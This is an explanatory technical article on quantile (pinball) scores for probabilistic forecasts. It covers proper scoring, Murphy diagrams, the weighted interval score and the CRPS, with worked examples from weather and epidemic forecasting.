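# Quantile (pinball) scores for probabilistic forecasts, and the naive reference forecasts they are compared with

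## Forecasts given as distributions, and what it takes to judge them

A probabilistic forecast gives probabilities for the values an uncertain quantity might take, whereas an ordinary forecast gives a single value. Weather services, central banks and public health agencies all publish probabilistic forecasts. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) gives the Bank of England's quarterly inflation report as an example. NOAA's *National Blend of Models (NBM) Upgraded to Version 5.0* (2026) describes how the US weather agency made its national digital forecasts fully probabilistic in May 2026 for every region except the oceanic one. Such forecasts are often written as a short list of quantiles. The quantile score, or pinball loss, grades each quantile against the observed value. The score means little on its own, so it is usually compared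 with the score of a deliberately simple forecast.

Suppose a forecaster gives tomorrow's high temperature in some town as 14.2, 16.0, 18.0, 20.0 and 21.8 °C, at the levels 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%. Each level is the forecast probability that the high stays below the corresponding temperature. The high therefore has a 10% chance of staying below 14.2 °C, is as likely to be above 18 °C as below, and has a 10% chance of passing 21.8 °C. The European weather centre ECMWF uses the same five levels in its charts for individual places. ECMWF's *Meteograms* explains that each chart summarises a large set of simulations of the same period by these five percentiles and the lowest and highest values.

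### Quantiles, densities and intervals

The cumulative distribution function, F, contains all statements of this kind. F(x) is the probability that the outcome is x or less, so here F(14.2) = 0.10 and F(18.0) = 0.50. F rises from 0 to 1 as x increases. The quantile at level τ is the value at which F equals τ, so the outcome falls below it with probability τ. For counts, where F moves in jumps, the quantile is the smallest value at which F is at least τ. A percentile is a quantile with its level expressed out of 100. Because F never decreases, quantiles cannot decrease as the level rises, so a list whose 75% quantile is below its 50% quantile does not describe a valid distribution.

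The density at x is the slope of F there, in probability per degree. The average density between two neighbouring quantiles is the difference in their levels divided by the difference in their values. Between 16.0 and 18.0 degrees it is 0.25/2.0, or 0.125 per degree, and between 20.0 and 21.8 degrees it is 0.15/1.8, or about 0.083 per degree. For a given difference in level, quantiles are therefore closest together around the values the forecaster thinks most likely.

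Two quantiles bound an interval. The outcome has a 10% chance of falling below 14.2 and a 10% chance of rising above 21.8, so it has an 80% chance of falling between them. This range is the 80% central prediction interval, "central" because it leaves equal probability on each side. The 25% and 75% quantiles bound the 50% central interval. In general, the central interval with probability 1 − α runs from the quantile at level α/2 to the quantile at level 1 − α/2. Other intervals also hold 80% of the probability, such as the one from the 5% to the 85% quantile. For a normal forecast like this one, that interval is about 8 degrees wide, while the central one is a little over 7.5 degrees wide.

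Five quantiles can fail to show that a distribution has two peaks. ECMWF warns of days when a cold front may or may not have arrived by noon, so that some simulations are warm, others are much cooler and few lie between. On a box chart, this only makes the boxes longer. A denser list of quantile levels would help, because a wide gap between two neighbouring quantiles in the middle would show how little probability lies there.

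The five temperatures come from a normal distribution with mean 18 and standard deviation 3. Subtracting 18 and dividing by 3 gives a unitless outcome with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the worked examples from here on use this scale. Multiplying a distance on this scale by 3 converts it back to degrees.

| Level | Tomorrow's high (°C) | Same forecast, mean 0 and standard deviation 1 |
|---|---|---|
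| 10% | 14.2 | −1.28 |
| 25% | 16.0 | −0.67 |
| 50% | 18.0 | 0 |
| 75% | 20.0 | 0.67 |
| 90% | 21.8 | 1.28 |

### Why one outcome settles nothing

Suppose tomorrow's high turns out to be 23 degrees. This wouldn't prove the forecast wrong, because the forecaster gave a 10% chance of more than 21.8, and under the full normal curve the chance of more than 23 is nearly 5%, or about one day in twenty. A high of exactly 18 would prove just as little, since a forecaster with a much wider or much narrower distribution around 18 could claim the same success. The difficulty, as Gneiting and colleagues put it, is that the forecast is a distribution and the observation is one number. An outcome in a range to which the forecaster gave probability zero would refute the forecast, but quantiles at levels strictly between 0 and 1 don't rule out any outcome.

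Probabilistic forecasts are therefore usually judged as a set, as JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a reference site written by meteorologists, recommends. Over a few hundred days, outcomes should fall below the 10% quantile about 10% of the time, below the median about half the time, and so on for the other quantiles. This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration, or reliability by many meteorologists.

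Colin (2024), in *Verification of Probabilistic Temperature Forecasts in the NWS Graphical Forecast Editor (GFE)*, made this check on the US National Weather Service's blended guidance. Between September 2022 and August 2023, the median forecast of the daily high was warmer than the observed high 54.99% of the time, where 50% would be right. For a version that Colin derived from the errors of similar past forecasts, the figure was 52.06%. At a single place with one independent forecast a day, chance alone would typically shift the figure by about 2.7 percentage points over the 343 days, so an excess of five points would be only suggestive. A grid of many places supplies more independent cases, but fewer than the number of places suggests, because neighbouring places have similar weather.

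A good forecast must be sharp as well as calibrated. Sharpness is how narrow the forecast distribution is. It depends only on the forecasts, so one can measure it before any outcome is known. Gneiting and colleagues use an artificial example to separate the two qualities. Each day's outcome is the state of the atmosphere, which a forecaster can in principle know, plus unpredictable noise. On a scale where the outcome has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, state and noise each contribute half the variance. The ideal forecaster knows the state and centres a distribution on it, with a standard deviation of 0.71. The 80% interval is then 1.81 wide and covers 80% of outcomes.

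A forecaster who ignores the state could issue the long-run distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, every day. This forecaster is calibrated, and 80% of outcomes land in the 80% interval. But the forecasts are less sharp than the ideal forecaster's, because the interval is 2.56 wide instead of 1.81, about 40% wider, and it is the same in a heatwave as in a cold snap. Another forecaster knows the state but gets its sign backwards, predicting cold when warmth is coming. These intervals are as narrow as the ideal forecaster's, but they are miscalibrated and cover only 43% of outcomes.

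Counting frequencies will catch the second of these forecasters but miss the first, and it can miss worse ones too. Gneiting and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes and, for each forecaster, evaluated the forecast's cumulative distribution function F at each outcome. For a calibrated forecaster, these values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. They spread nearly evenly for the ideal forecaster and the one who ignored the state, but also for two forecasters with errors built in. One of those two gave each day's forecast at random to one of three biased students, whose errors cancelled in the histogram. Gneiting and colleagues recommend looking for the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated. This is a sound principle, but it doesn't settle how to trade a little calibration against a little sharpness.

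### Scores that reward honesty

A score resolves the trade-off by assigning one number to each pair of forecast and outcome, and forecasters can be compared by their average scores over many cases. But some plausible scores are unsuitable, which is easiest to see by trying an obvious one.

Suppose a tournament asks for 80% intervals and deducts one point only when the outcome lands outside the interval. A forecaster who believes the temperature distribution above expects to lose 0.2 points a day by submitting 14.2 to 21.8 °C, but would lose no points by submitting −100 to 100 °C. The rule therefore favours a useless interval that does not reflect anyone's beliefs. The organisers might instead reward coverage as close as possible to 80%, but a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather could achieve exactly 80% by submitting −100 to 100 °C on four days out of five and 500 to 501 °C on the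 fifth.

The same weakness appears in forecasts of yes-or-no events. JWGFVR gives a hypothetical year with 105 rainy days, of which the forecaster correctly predicted 82, a hit rate of 78%. Forecasting rain every day would raise the hit rate to 100%, but it would also produce 260 false alarms, which the hit rate does not count.

A proper score is one that removes the temptation. Write S(P, y) for the penalty when a forecaster reports the distribution P and the outcome is y, and S(P, Q) for the average penalty the forecaster should expect if the outcome really follows Q. With lower scores better, S is proper when

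S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q.

A score is proper if a forecaster who believes the outcome has distribution Q can do no better, in expectation, than to report Q, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace the idea to Glenn Brier, who in 1950 looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", and credit its first clear statement to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy. Brier's own rule, for an event that either happens (y = 1) or does not (y = 0), gives a penalty of (p − y)² for a stated probability p. A forecaster who thinks rain is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.21 from saying 70%, 0.25 from saying 50%, and 0.30 from saying 100%.

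Meteorologists have long used the word "hedging" for issuing a forecast that differs from one's judgement. *On equitable scoring functions and optimal forecasting behaviour* (2026) uses the term in that sense and points out that proper scores discourage hedging before the forecast is issued. Because they do so only in expectation, a forecaster who hedges may still score better on a given day by luck, which is one more reason to average scores over many days.

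*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) describes two improper scores used in FluSight, the influenza forecasting challenge of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The first, used until the 2018/19 season, also counted probability in categories near the correct one. The second was a modified logarithmic score. The plain version, the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened, is proper, but the organisers cut it off at −10 to avoid infinite penalties, which makes it improper. Any probability below about 0.005% then scores the same as zero, so a forecaster loses nothing by giving such outcomes zero probability and can move that probability to outcomes where it could raise the score.

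The quantile score penalizes a forecast quantile by its distance from the outcome, with misses above and below weighted according to the quantile's level. The score is proper, but it is not strictly proper for the whole distribution because it uses only the quantiles. Two distributions that share the five scored quantiles therefore get the same penalty. In the long run, the true distribution scores better than any other under every strictly proper score, but Waghmare and Ziegel point out that the ranking of two imperfect forecasters can depend on which score is used, even with unlimited data.

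### Why collect quantiles

*The Zoltar forecast archive*, a paper about a public store of forecasts, describes the main ways to give a distribution besides quantiles. A forecaster can name a known family, such as the normal, and give its parameters, or can send random draws from the distribution. The organiser can also divide the possible values into bins, and the forecaster then gives a probability for each. Quantiles give less detail than any of these, but unlike bins, they don't require anyone to fix a range in advance.

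Earlier forecasting challenges for influenza and dengue used bins, which worked because past seasons showed roughly what to expect. For COVID-19 in 2020, Bracher and colleagues argue, a sensible set of bins may not have been feasible, because the range of outcomes varied so much between places and over time and teams were working under such time pressure. Bins ten deaths wide might suit a small state in a quiet week but be far too narrow for the whole country in a bad one. The COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts for the United States, therefore asked teams for 23 quantiles, at levels of 1%, 2.5% and 5%, then every 5% up to 95%, then 97.5% and 99%. These give a median and eleven central intervals. The same levels can be used whether there are ten deaths or ten thousand, because each team supplies the values.

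Bins also cause trouble in economic forecasting. The US Survey of Professional Forecasters asks for probabilities over eleven ranges of growth in gross domestic product, and it redefined those ranges in the second quarter of 2020. The Philadelphia Fed's *Second Quarter 2020 Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020) reports that forecasters expected output to fall 5.6% over the year. If the lowest bin is "below −3%", a forecast like that falls in the open-ended bin, which does not distinguish a bad recession from a catastrophic one.

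Using more quantile levels gives a more detailed forecast but produces more data. Cramer, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*, report that the Hub collected only seven quantiles for case counts because those forecasts covered more than 3,000 counties. Its files still held over 92 million predictions by May 2022. FluSight also switched to quantiles, with the same 23 levels, and *Multi‐Model Ensembles in Infectious Disease and Public Health* uses its quantile forecasts from the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons.

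A list of quantiles leaves out part of the forecast distribution. A 99% quantile of 500 deaths does not show whether the remaining 1% of the distribution extends to 600 deaths or to 60,000. Separate lists for next week and the week after do not show whether a bad first week makes a bad second week more likely. The logarithmic score cannot be computed from quantiles alone because it needs the probability or density at the outcome, so anyone who collects only quantiles needs a score that works from them.

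## The quantile score at one level

The quantile score needs three numbers: a forecast quantile q, its level τ and the outcome y. The penalty is

τ × (y − q) if the outcome is above the forecast,

(1 − τ) × (q − y) if the outcome is at or below it.

Suppose a forecaster gives 25 °C as the 90% quantile of tomorrow's high. If the high is 30 °C, 5 degrees above the forecast, the penalty is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5. If it is 20 °C, 5 degrees below the forecast, the penalty is only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. A 90% quantile should lie above most outcomes, so an outcome below it is expected and is penalized lightly.

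Plotted against the outcome, the score is a V made of two straight lines that meet at zero where the outcome equals the forecast. The score rises by τ for each unit the outcome is above the forecast and by 1 − τ for each unit it is below. At level 0.5 the two rates are equal, and the score is half the absolute error. At other levels the V is lopsided and looks a little like a tick or check mark, which fits two of the score's other names, tick loss and check loss.

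| Outcome, when the forecast is 25 | Score at level 0.1 | Score at level 0.5 | Score at level 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 9.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 35 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 9.0 |

The score has the same unit as the outcome, here degrees. Statisticians often write both cases in one line, as (1{y ≤ q} − τ)(q − y), where 1{y ≤ q} equals 1 if the outcome is at or below the forecast and 0 otherwise.

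### Why the true quantile scores best

Let the outcome have the cumulative distribution function F, and suppose the forecaster raises the forecast q by a tiny amount. With probability F(q) the outcome is at or below q. The forecast then moves further from it, and the penalty grows at the rate 1 − τ. With probability 1 − F(q) the outcome is above q, and the penalty shrinks at the rate τ. The slope of the expected score in q is therefore

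(1 − τ)F(q) − τ(1 − F(q)) = F(q) − τ.

The slope of the expected score is negative while F(q) is less than τ and positive once F(q) is greater than τ. The expected score is lowest, and therefore best, where F(q) reaches τ, which is the definition of the quantile at level τ. The argument assumes only that the distribution has a finite mean, because otherwise every forecast has an infinite expected score.

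For the standard normal outcome of the worked examples and level 0.9, the numbers are as follows.

| Forecast of the 90% quantile | F(q) | Slope, F(q) − 0.9 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.40 | 0.399 |
| 0.67 | 0.75 | −0.15 | 0.217 |
| 1.28 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.175 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.08 | 0.208 |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.10 | 0.300 |

Even the true quantile has an expected score of 0.175, because the outcome varies. The expected score also changes little near its minimum. A small error in the forecast raises it by about half the density at the quantile times the square of the error, so a forecast of the 90% quantile that is 0.2 too high raises the expected score by only about 2%. It takes many outcomes to tell such a forecast from the right one.

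A score is *consistent* for a quantile if forecasters minimise their expected score by reporting that quantile. Propriety is the equivalent property for scores of a whole distribution. Gneiting (2010) proves in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that applying a consistent score to the quantile of a forecast distribution gives a proper score for the distribution.

### When there is no single best forecast

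The slope of the expected score can be zero over a range of forecasts. For a fair die, the chance of rolling x or less is one half for every x from 3 up to, but not including, 4. At level 0.5, every forecast from 3 to 4 is therefore a median and has the same expected score, 0.75. The usual convention is to take the smallest median, 3.

ECMWF's forecasts for cold-front days can have two peaks, which makes a range of median forecasts almost equally good. If half the probability lies between 10 and 12 degrees and the other half between 18 and 20, any median forecast from 12 to 18 has the same expected score. The actual scores on the day will differ, since 12 does well if the front comes and 18 does well if it does not. If a little probability lies in the gap, there is a single best forecast, but its expected score is only slightly better than those of other forecasts in the gap.

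With counts, F can also jump past τ without equalling it. For the die at level 0.9, F is 0.83 just below 6 and 1 at 6. The slope of the expected score changes from negative to positive there, so 6 is the only best forecast.

### The stock-keeping reading

The two slopes can represent the losses from stocking too little and too much. Suppose a baker makes loaves for 1 euro each, sells them for 4 and throws away any left in the evening. If the baker makes q loaves and customers want y, the loss compared with perfect foresight is 3 × (y − q) euros in missed profit when bread runs short, and q − y euros in wasted bread when some is left over. This is four times the quantile score at level 0.75, so the baker minimizes the expected loss by making as many loaves as the 75% quantile of demand.

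In general, the right level is the cost of one unit too few divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of one unit too many. Operations researchers call this the newsvendor problem. If demand is roughly normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 20, the baker should make about 113 loaves, which gives an expected loss of about 25 euros a day. Baking 100 loaves, the average demand, gives an expected loss of about 32 euros.

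Gneiting (2011), in *Quantiles as optimal point forecasts*, describes the level of a quantile as reflecting the losses from forecasting too low and too high, which may differ. Lieli, Stinchcombe and Grolmusz also note that the marginal losses in each direction determine which quantile is best. A 90% quantile is therefore the best forecast for someone who loses nine times as much from each unit of shortage as from each unit of surplus. A hospital planning beds, or an online grocer whose customers react badly to missing items, might want a higher level.

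This interpretation assumes that the tenth missing loaf costs the baker as much as the first. If disappointed customers never return, or if the baker can sell a few leftover loaves cheaply but not a hundred, the cost is no longer proportional to the number of missing or leftover loaves. Some of these nonlinear costs do not change the best order, and the family of scores described below consists of exactly those.

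### From decision theory to forecast evaluation

The score began as a loss function in decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty. Gneiting cites Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer's 1961 book for the result that the quantile minimises the expected loss. In 1978 the econometricians Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett used the same function for quantile regression. Ordinary regression chooses the line with the smallest sum of squared errors and so estimates an average. Quantile regression chooses the line with the smallest sum of quantile scores, so at level 0.9 about nine tenths of the data points lie below it. Many forecasting models get their quantiles this way, so the same function can be used both to fit a model and to evaluate its forecasts.

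Using the quantile score to compare forecasters needed a further argument, because people had long asked for "a forecast" and then applied whatever error measure was customary. Gneiting simulated 100,000 days of a volatile asset price to show how this can go wrong. A statistician, who knew the process generating the prices, forecast the true mean each day, while a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The mean absolute error, which is twice the quantile score at level 0.5, was 0.97 for the statistician and 0.96 for the pessimist.

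The absolute error is consistent for the median, but the statistician had reported the mean, which for this skewed price was more than twice the median. A forecaster with the same knowledge who reported the median scored 0.86 and beat both earlier forecasters. Gneiting concludes that whoever collects forecasts must either announce the score beforehand or name the quantity, such as the mean or a particular quantile, and use a score that is consistent for it.

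### Other scores for the same quantile

Naming the quantile still leaves a choice of score. Take any function g that never decreases, and replace the forecast and the outcome by g of each:

(1{y ≤ q} − τ)(g(q) − g(y)).

These are the generalised piecewise linear scores, and the ordinary quantile score is the one with g(x) = x. All of them are consistent for the quantile at level τ, because a quantile depends only on the order of the values, and g keeps that order. For example, if 90% of outcomes fall below 25, then 90% of their logarithms fall below the logarithm of 25. *Model Comparison and Calibration Assessment* (Fissler, Lorentzen and Mayer, 2023), a guide for actuaries, shows that the general version multiplies the slope of the ordinary expected score, F(q) − τ, by the slope of g. The new slope, g′(q) × (F(q) − τ), changes sign at the same place.

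Conversely, under mild smoothness conditions, every score consistent for a quantile has this form, up to a term that depends only on the outcome. Gneiting states this as a theorem, combining results that Thomson published in 1979 and Saerens in 2000.

The choice of g determines which errors count most. At level 0.9, the ordinary score is 22.5 for a forecast of 25 deaths when 50 occur, and 225 for a forecast of 250 when 500 occur. With g the logarithm, both forecasts score 0.62 because both outcomes are double the forecast. An organiser who wants small and large states to count alike might prefer the logarithm.

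The choice of score can reverse the ranking of two imperfect forecasters, as it can with scores for whole distributions. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) gives an example with 10,000 simulated products, where each product's time to failure is the sum of three random parts. Three forecasters, Hannah, Penny and Omar, know the first two parts but not the third, which averages one month. Hannah has the correct distribution for the third part, while Penny assumes it averages half a month and Omar three months. The correct 90% quantile is the sum of the known parts plus 2.3 months, but Penny adds 1.15 and Omar adds 6.9. About 32% of failures come later than Penny's quantile and about 0.1% come later than Omar's, when 10% should.

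Taggart and colleagues then computed the ordinary quantile score and another score from the same family with g(x) = min(x, 6), which treats every time beyond six months as six months.

| Forecaster | Mean quantile score at level 0.9 | Same, with times capped at 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Hannah (correct) | 0.229 | 0.082 |
| Penny (too early) | 0.325 | 0.126 |
| Omar (too late) | 0.593 | 0.096 |

Penny beats Omar on the ordinary score but loses on the capped one, because the cap removes most of Omar's penalty. If the known parts add up to 4 months and the product fails at 5, his forecast of 10.9 is 5.9 months too high on the ordinary score but only 1 month too high on the capped one. Penny's forecasts are too low, so they more often stay below the cap and keep their penalties. Such caps arise in practice. At the Australian Bureau of Meteorology, where Taggart and colleagues work, a river forecast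 may run for only seven days, so for some floods forecasters know only that the model predicts none within the week.

Penny is too low and Omar is too high. When two forecasts err on opposite sides of the true quantile like this, their ranking depends on how g weights the two errors. If two forecasts of the same distribution err on the same side, the nearer one has an expected score at least as good as the other's under every member of the family, because the slope of the expected score never changes sign between the true quantile and the further forecast.

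Patton (2019), in *Comparing Possibly Misspecified Forecasts*, shows that a reversal cannot happen if one forecaster has all the information the other has, both use correct models, and neither has had to estimate parameters from limited data. Few real comparisons meet all three conditions, and Patton shows that the ranking can depend on the score when any of them fails. He advises telling forecasters the exact score in advance, not just the quantile. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026), in *Variable transformations in consistent loss functions*, repeat the advice for people who train models.

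### Murphy diagrams

Patton's advice is hard to follow when a forecast has many users. A national weather service, for example, cannot know what each farmer and each airport loses by a wrong forecast. Ehm, Gneiting and colleagues (2015), in *Of Quantiles and Expectiles*, show how to check whether a ranking holds for every score in the family.

They break each score into elementary pieces, one for each threshold θ. The elementary score at θ is

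τ if the forecast is at or below θ and the outcome is above it,

1 − τ if the outcome is at or below θ and the forecast is above it,

0 if both are on the same side.

Every score in the family is a weighted total of these pieces, and the function g sets the weights. The ordinary quantile score gives every threshold equal weight. With a forecast of 25, an outcome of 30 and a level of 0.9, each threshold from 25 up to 30 contributes 0.9, so the total over those 5 degrees is 4.5, as before. The capped score in the product example gives equal weight to thresholds below six months and none to the rest.

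Each elementary score corresponds to a bet. Suppose a ticket costs 1 euro and returns 10 if the outcome exceeds θ. The buyer gains 9 euros or loses 1, so the ticket is worth buying when the chance of exceeding θ is more than 10%, that is, when the 90% quantile is above θ. A bettor who follows a quantile forecast will sometimes stay out and miss a gain of 9, and sometimes buy and lose 1. The elementary score penalizes these two errors by 0.9 and 0.1, so it equals the bettor's regret divided by 10. Decisions about precautions have the same form, with the price of protection in place of the ticket price.

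A Murphy diagram, which Ehm and colleagues name after the meteorologist Allan Murphy, plots each forecaster's average elementary score against θ. The area under a curve is the forecaster's mean quantile score. A forecaster whose curve is never above the other's does at least as well under every score in the family, and so for every bettor. If the curves cross, which forecaster does better depends on the score. Penny's and Omar's curves must cross, because the area under Penny's is larger below six months but smaller overall.

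With real data, the average curves change only where θ passes a forecast or an outcome, so comparing two forecasters over n cases requires checking at most 3n thresholds.

Ehm and colleagues drew the diagram for 90% quantiles from the forecasters in the artificial weather example. The ideal forecaster's curve is the lowest throughout, as theory requires. The curve of the forecaster who ignores the state of the atmosphere crosses that of a forecaster who mixes the correct distribution with a copy of it shifted up or down at random, so neither is better for every user. The ordinary quantile score would still rank one above the other, and some users would be worse off following that ranking.

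They also compared two methods of forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at the Stateline wind energy centre in the Pacific Northwest of the United States, over 5,136 hours in 2003. One method took account of changing wind regimes, and the other was a simple autoregressive model, which predicts from recent values. Both methods' 90% quantiles were above the outcome about 90% of the time, but the regime-based method's quantiles averaged 9.2 metres per second and the autoregressive model's 9.7. The Murphy diagram also favoured the regime-based method, which is stronger evidence than a single mean score because a wind farm and a grid operator may care about different thresholds.

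One forecast's curve can be lower than another's at some threshold by chance. Ehm and colleagues add 95% confidence bands for the difference between two curves, but the bands apply to one threshold at a time. *Testing Forecast Accuracy of Expectiles and Quantiles* (2017) gives formal tests of whether one forecast outperforms another under all consistent scores at once.

### Comparison with the logarithmic score

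The logarithmic score, here with its sign reversed so that lower is better, ignores how much probability the forecast put near the outcome. It is infinite if the forecast gave the outcome itself no probability, whereas the quantile score grows only in proportion to the distance between the quantile and the outcome. If a forecaster gives 21.8 °C as the 90% quantile and rules out anything above 25 °C, and the high is 28 °C, the logarithmic score is infinite and the quantile score is 0.9 × (28 − 21.8), or about 5.6.

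Bracher and colleagues give an example in which the logarithmic score and the quantile score favor different forecasts. Forecast F for a count has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 31, and forecast G has a mean of 80 and a standard deviation of 27. The outcome is 190. F gave that number a probability of about 1 in 12,000 and G about 1 in 16,000, because F is more spread out. The logarithmic penalty is therefore smaller for F, at 9.37 against 9.69 for G. But G's quantiles are generally nearer to 190. Its 95% quantile is 128 and F's is 118, so the quantile score at that level favors G, with a penalty of 58.9 against 68.4 for F.

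Bracher and colleagues used the weighted interval score (WIS), which combines quantile scores at many levels. The corrected WIS values, given in Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2022), *Correction*, are 105.3 for F and 88.9 for G. The original paper printed 103.9 and 87.8, and G scores better in both versions. If the count were hospital beds, a planner who prepared for the 95% quantile would have been 62 beds short with G and 72 short with F.

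The disagreement also occurs over many outcomes. Taggart and colleagues include a forecaster, Muli, who knows only the first of the three parts but describes the rest correctly. Over the 10,000 products, Muli's 90% quantiles score clearly better than Omar's, 0.372 against 0.593. Omar has the better logarithmic score, 1.43 against 1.86. Although Omar's distributions extend much too far to the right, which makes his 90% quantiles poor, they usually put more density than Muli's where the failure happens because he has better information.

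Both verdicts are defensible. Bracher and colleagues cite Robert Winkler's view that scores based only on the probability given to the outcome suit inference, while sensitivity to distance is reasonable for many decisions. They prefer a distance-sensitive score for COVID-19 deaths because forecasts were likely to miss badly now and then, and the logarithmic score's infinite penalties would have required a cut-off like FluSight's. If a single badly misguided forecast would have serious consequences, they think the logarithmic score may be the better choice.

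## Averaging the score over quantile levels

A forecast of five quantiles gets five quantile scores, but ranking forecasters usually requires a single number. The simplest choice is the mean quantile score, which is the sum of the scores at all levels divided by the number of levels. Suppose the forecast is the five-quantile one from the introduction, and tomorrow's high turns out to be 23 °C.

| Level | Forecast (°C) | Distance below the outcome | Quantile score |
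|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14.2 | 8.8 | 0.88 |
| 25% | 16.0 | 7.0 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 18.0 | 5.0 | 2.50 |
| 75% | 20.0 | 3.0 | 2.25 |
| 90% | 21.8 | 1.2 | 1.08 |

The scores add up to 8.46, so the mean quantile score is 1.69 degrees. The median contributes the most, even though the outcome is much further from the 10% quantile, because each degree the outcome lies above the 10% quantile adds only 0.1 to the score.

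To judge a forecaster over many days, one averages the score again over the days. The result is still proper because the true quantile gives the best expected score at each level separately, so misreporting one quantile cannot improve the score at another. Bracher and colleagues recommend sums or plain averages for this reason. They caution that when forecasts extend several weeks ahead, scores at long horizons vary more and can dominate the average, especially for cumulative counts, where errors build up. It therefore helps to look at each horizon separately as well.

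### Why the average over all levels is half the CRPS

With more and more evenly spaced levels, the mean quantile score approaches an average over every level between 0 and 1. That average is half of the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares the whole cumulative distribution function F with the outcome y:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx.

The CRPS is the integral, over all thresholds x, of the Brier score for the forecast probability that the outcome is x or less.

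The link with quantiles can be proved briefly using the elementary scores behind Murphy diagrams. The quantile score at each level is the integral of its elementary scores over all thresholds, so one can average over levels at each threshold first and then integrate over thresholds.

For a threshold x below the outcome, each quantile at or below x contributes its level τ, and the other quantiles contribute nothing. The quantiles at or below x are those at levels up to F(x), so the average over all levels is the integral of τ from 0 to F(x), which is F(x)²/2.

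For a threshold x at or above the outcome, the quantiles above x are those at levels τ greater than F(x), and each contributes 1 − τ. The average over all levels is the integral of 1 − τ from F(x) to 1, which is (1 − F(x))²/2.

In both cases the threshold contributes half of (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})². Adding up over all thresholds gives half the CRPS, so

CRPS = 2 × (quantile score averaged over all levels from 0 to 1).

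If a forecast puts all its probability on one number, all its quantiles equal that number. When the outcome is 5 degrees higher, the score at level τ is 5τ. The average over all levels is 2.5, and the CRPS is twice that, or 5, which equals the absolute error.

*Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (Allen, Ginsbourger and Ziegel, 2022) lists a third form of the CRPS, besides the threshold and quantile forms. It is the average distance between the outcome and a random draw from the forecast, minus half the average distance between two independent draws. This form suits forecasts that consist of a set of simulations, because it can be computed without a formula for F or a choice of quantile levels.

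### The weighted interval score

Epidemiologists usually give forecasts as a median and several central intervals, and the weighted interval score (WIS) is the mean quantile score written in terms of these. For the central interval from l to u with probability 1 − α, the interval score is the width u − l, plus 2/α times the distance from the interval to the outcome if the outcome lies outside it. The 80% interval from 14.2 to 21.8 °C has α = 0.2, so an outcome of 23 °C gives a score of 7.6 + 10 × 1.2 = 19.6.

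Multiplying the interval score by α/2 gives the sum of the quantile scores at the two ends. Here 0.1 × 19.6 = 1.96, which is the 0.88 at the 10% level plus the 1.08 at the 90% level. The same holds for any outcome. If y lies inside the interval, the two quantile scores are α/2 × (y − l) and α/2 × (u − y), which add up to α/2 times the width. If y lies above the interval, they add up to α/2 times the width plus y − u, and if it lies below, the added term is l − y.

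The WIS for K intervals and a median m is

WIS = (½|y − m| + the sum over intervals of α/2 × interval score) / (K + ½).

The numerator is the sum of all 2K + 1 quantile scores, since ½|y − m| is the quantile score of the median. The WIS divides this sum by K + ½ instead of 2K + 1, so it is exactly twice the mean quantile score on the same levels. In the temperature example, the WIS is 8.46/2.5 = 3.38, twice the mean of 1.69. With no intervals, the WIS is the absolute error of the median. The interval form also allows the part of the score due to width to be separated from the part due to misses.

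Organisers differ on whether to include the factor of 2, which causes confusion. Bracher and colleagues note that the 2014 Global Energy Forecasting Competition used half of what they call the WIS, so a score of 10 from that competition would correspond to a WIS of 20.

### What a perfect forecast scores

The expected score of a perfect forecast depends on the level. Let the outcome be standard normal and let z be the true quantile at level τ. The average amount by which the outcome exceeds z, counting outcomes below z as zero, is φ(z) − z(1 − τ), where φ is the normal density. The average amount by which it falls short is φ(z) + zτ. Weighting these by τ and 1 − τ gives

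τ[φ(z) − z(1 − τ)] + (1 − τ)[φ(z) + zτ] = φ(z),

because the terms in z cancel. The expected score of the true quantile is the height of the normal curve there.

| Level | True quantile | Expected quantile score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.399 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 0.318 |
| 90% | 1.28 | 0.175 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 0.103 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 0.027 |

The scores at levels below 50% mirror these. The average of φ(z) over all levels is the integral of φ(z)² over z, which is 1/(2√π), or about 0.282. The CRPS is twice the average pinball score over all levels, so the perfect forecast has an average CRPS of about 0.564. The mean over a finite set of levels depends on which levels are included.

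| Levels scored | Mean quantile score of the perfect forecast | Twice the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 50% only | 0.399 | 0.798 |
| 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% | 0.277 | 0.554 |
| 10%, 20%, … 90% | 0.309 | 0.617 |
| The 23 levels of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub | 0.252 | 0.503 |
| 1%, 2%, … 99% | 0.285 | 0.570 |
| All levels | 0.282 | 0.564 |

The same perfect forecast scores between 0.252 and 0.399 across the rows, so scores from different grids cannot be compared. For example, a perfect forecast of an outcome with a 20% larger standard deviation would score 0.302 on the Hub's levels, which looks better than the 0.309 that a perfect forecast of the standard normal outcome gets on nine levels.

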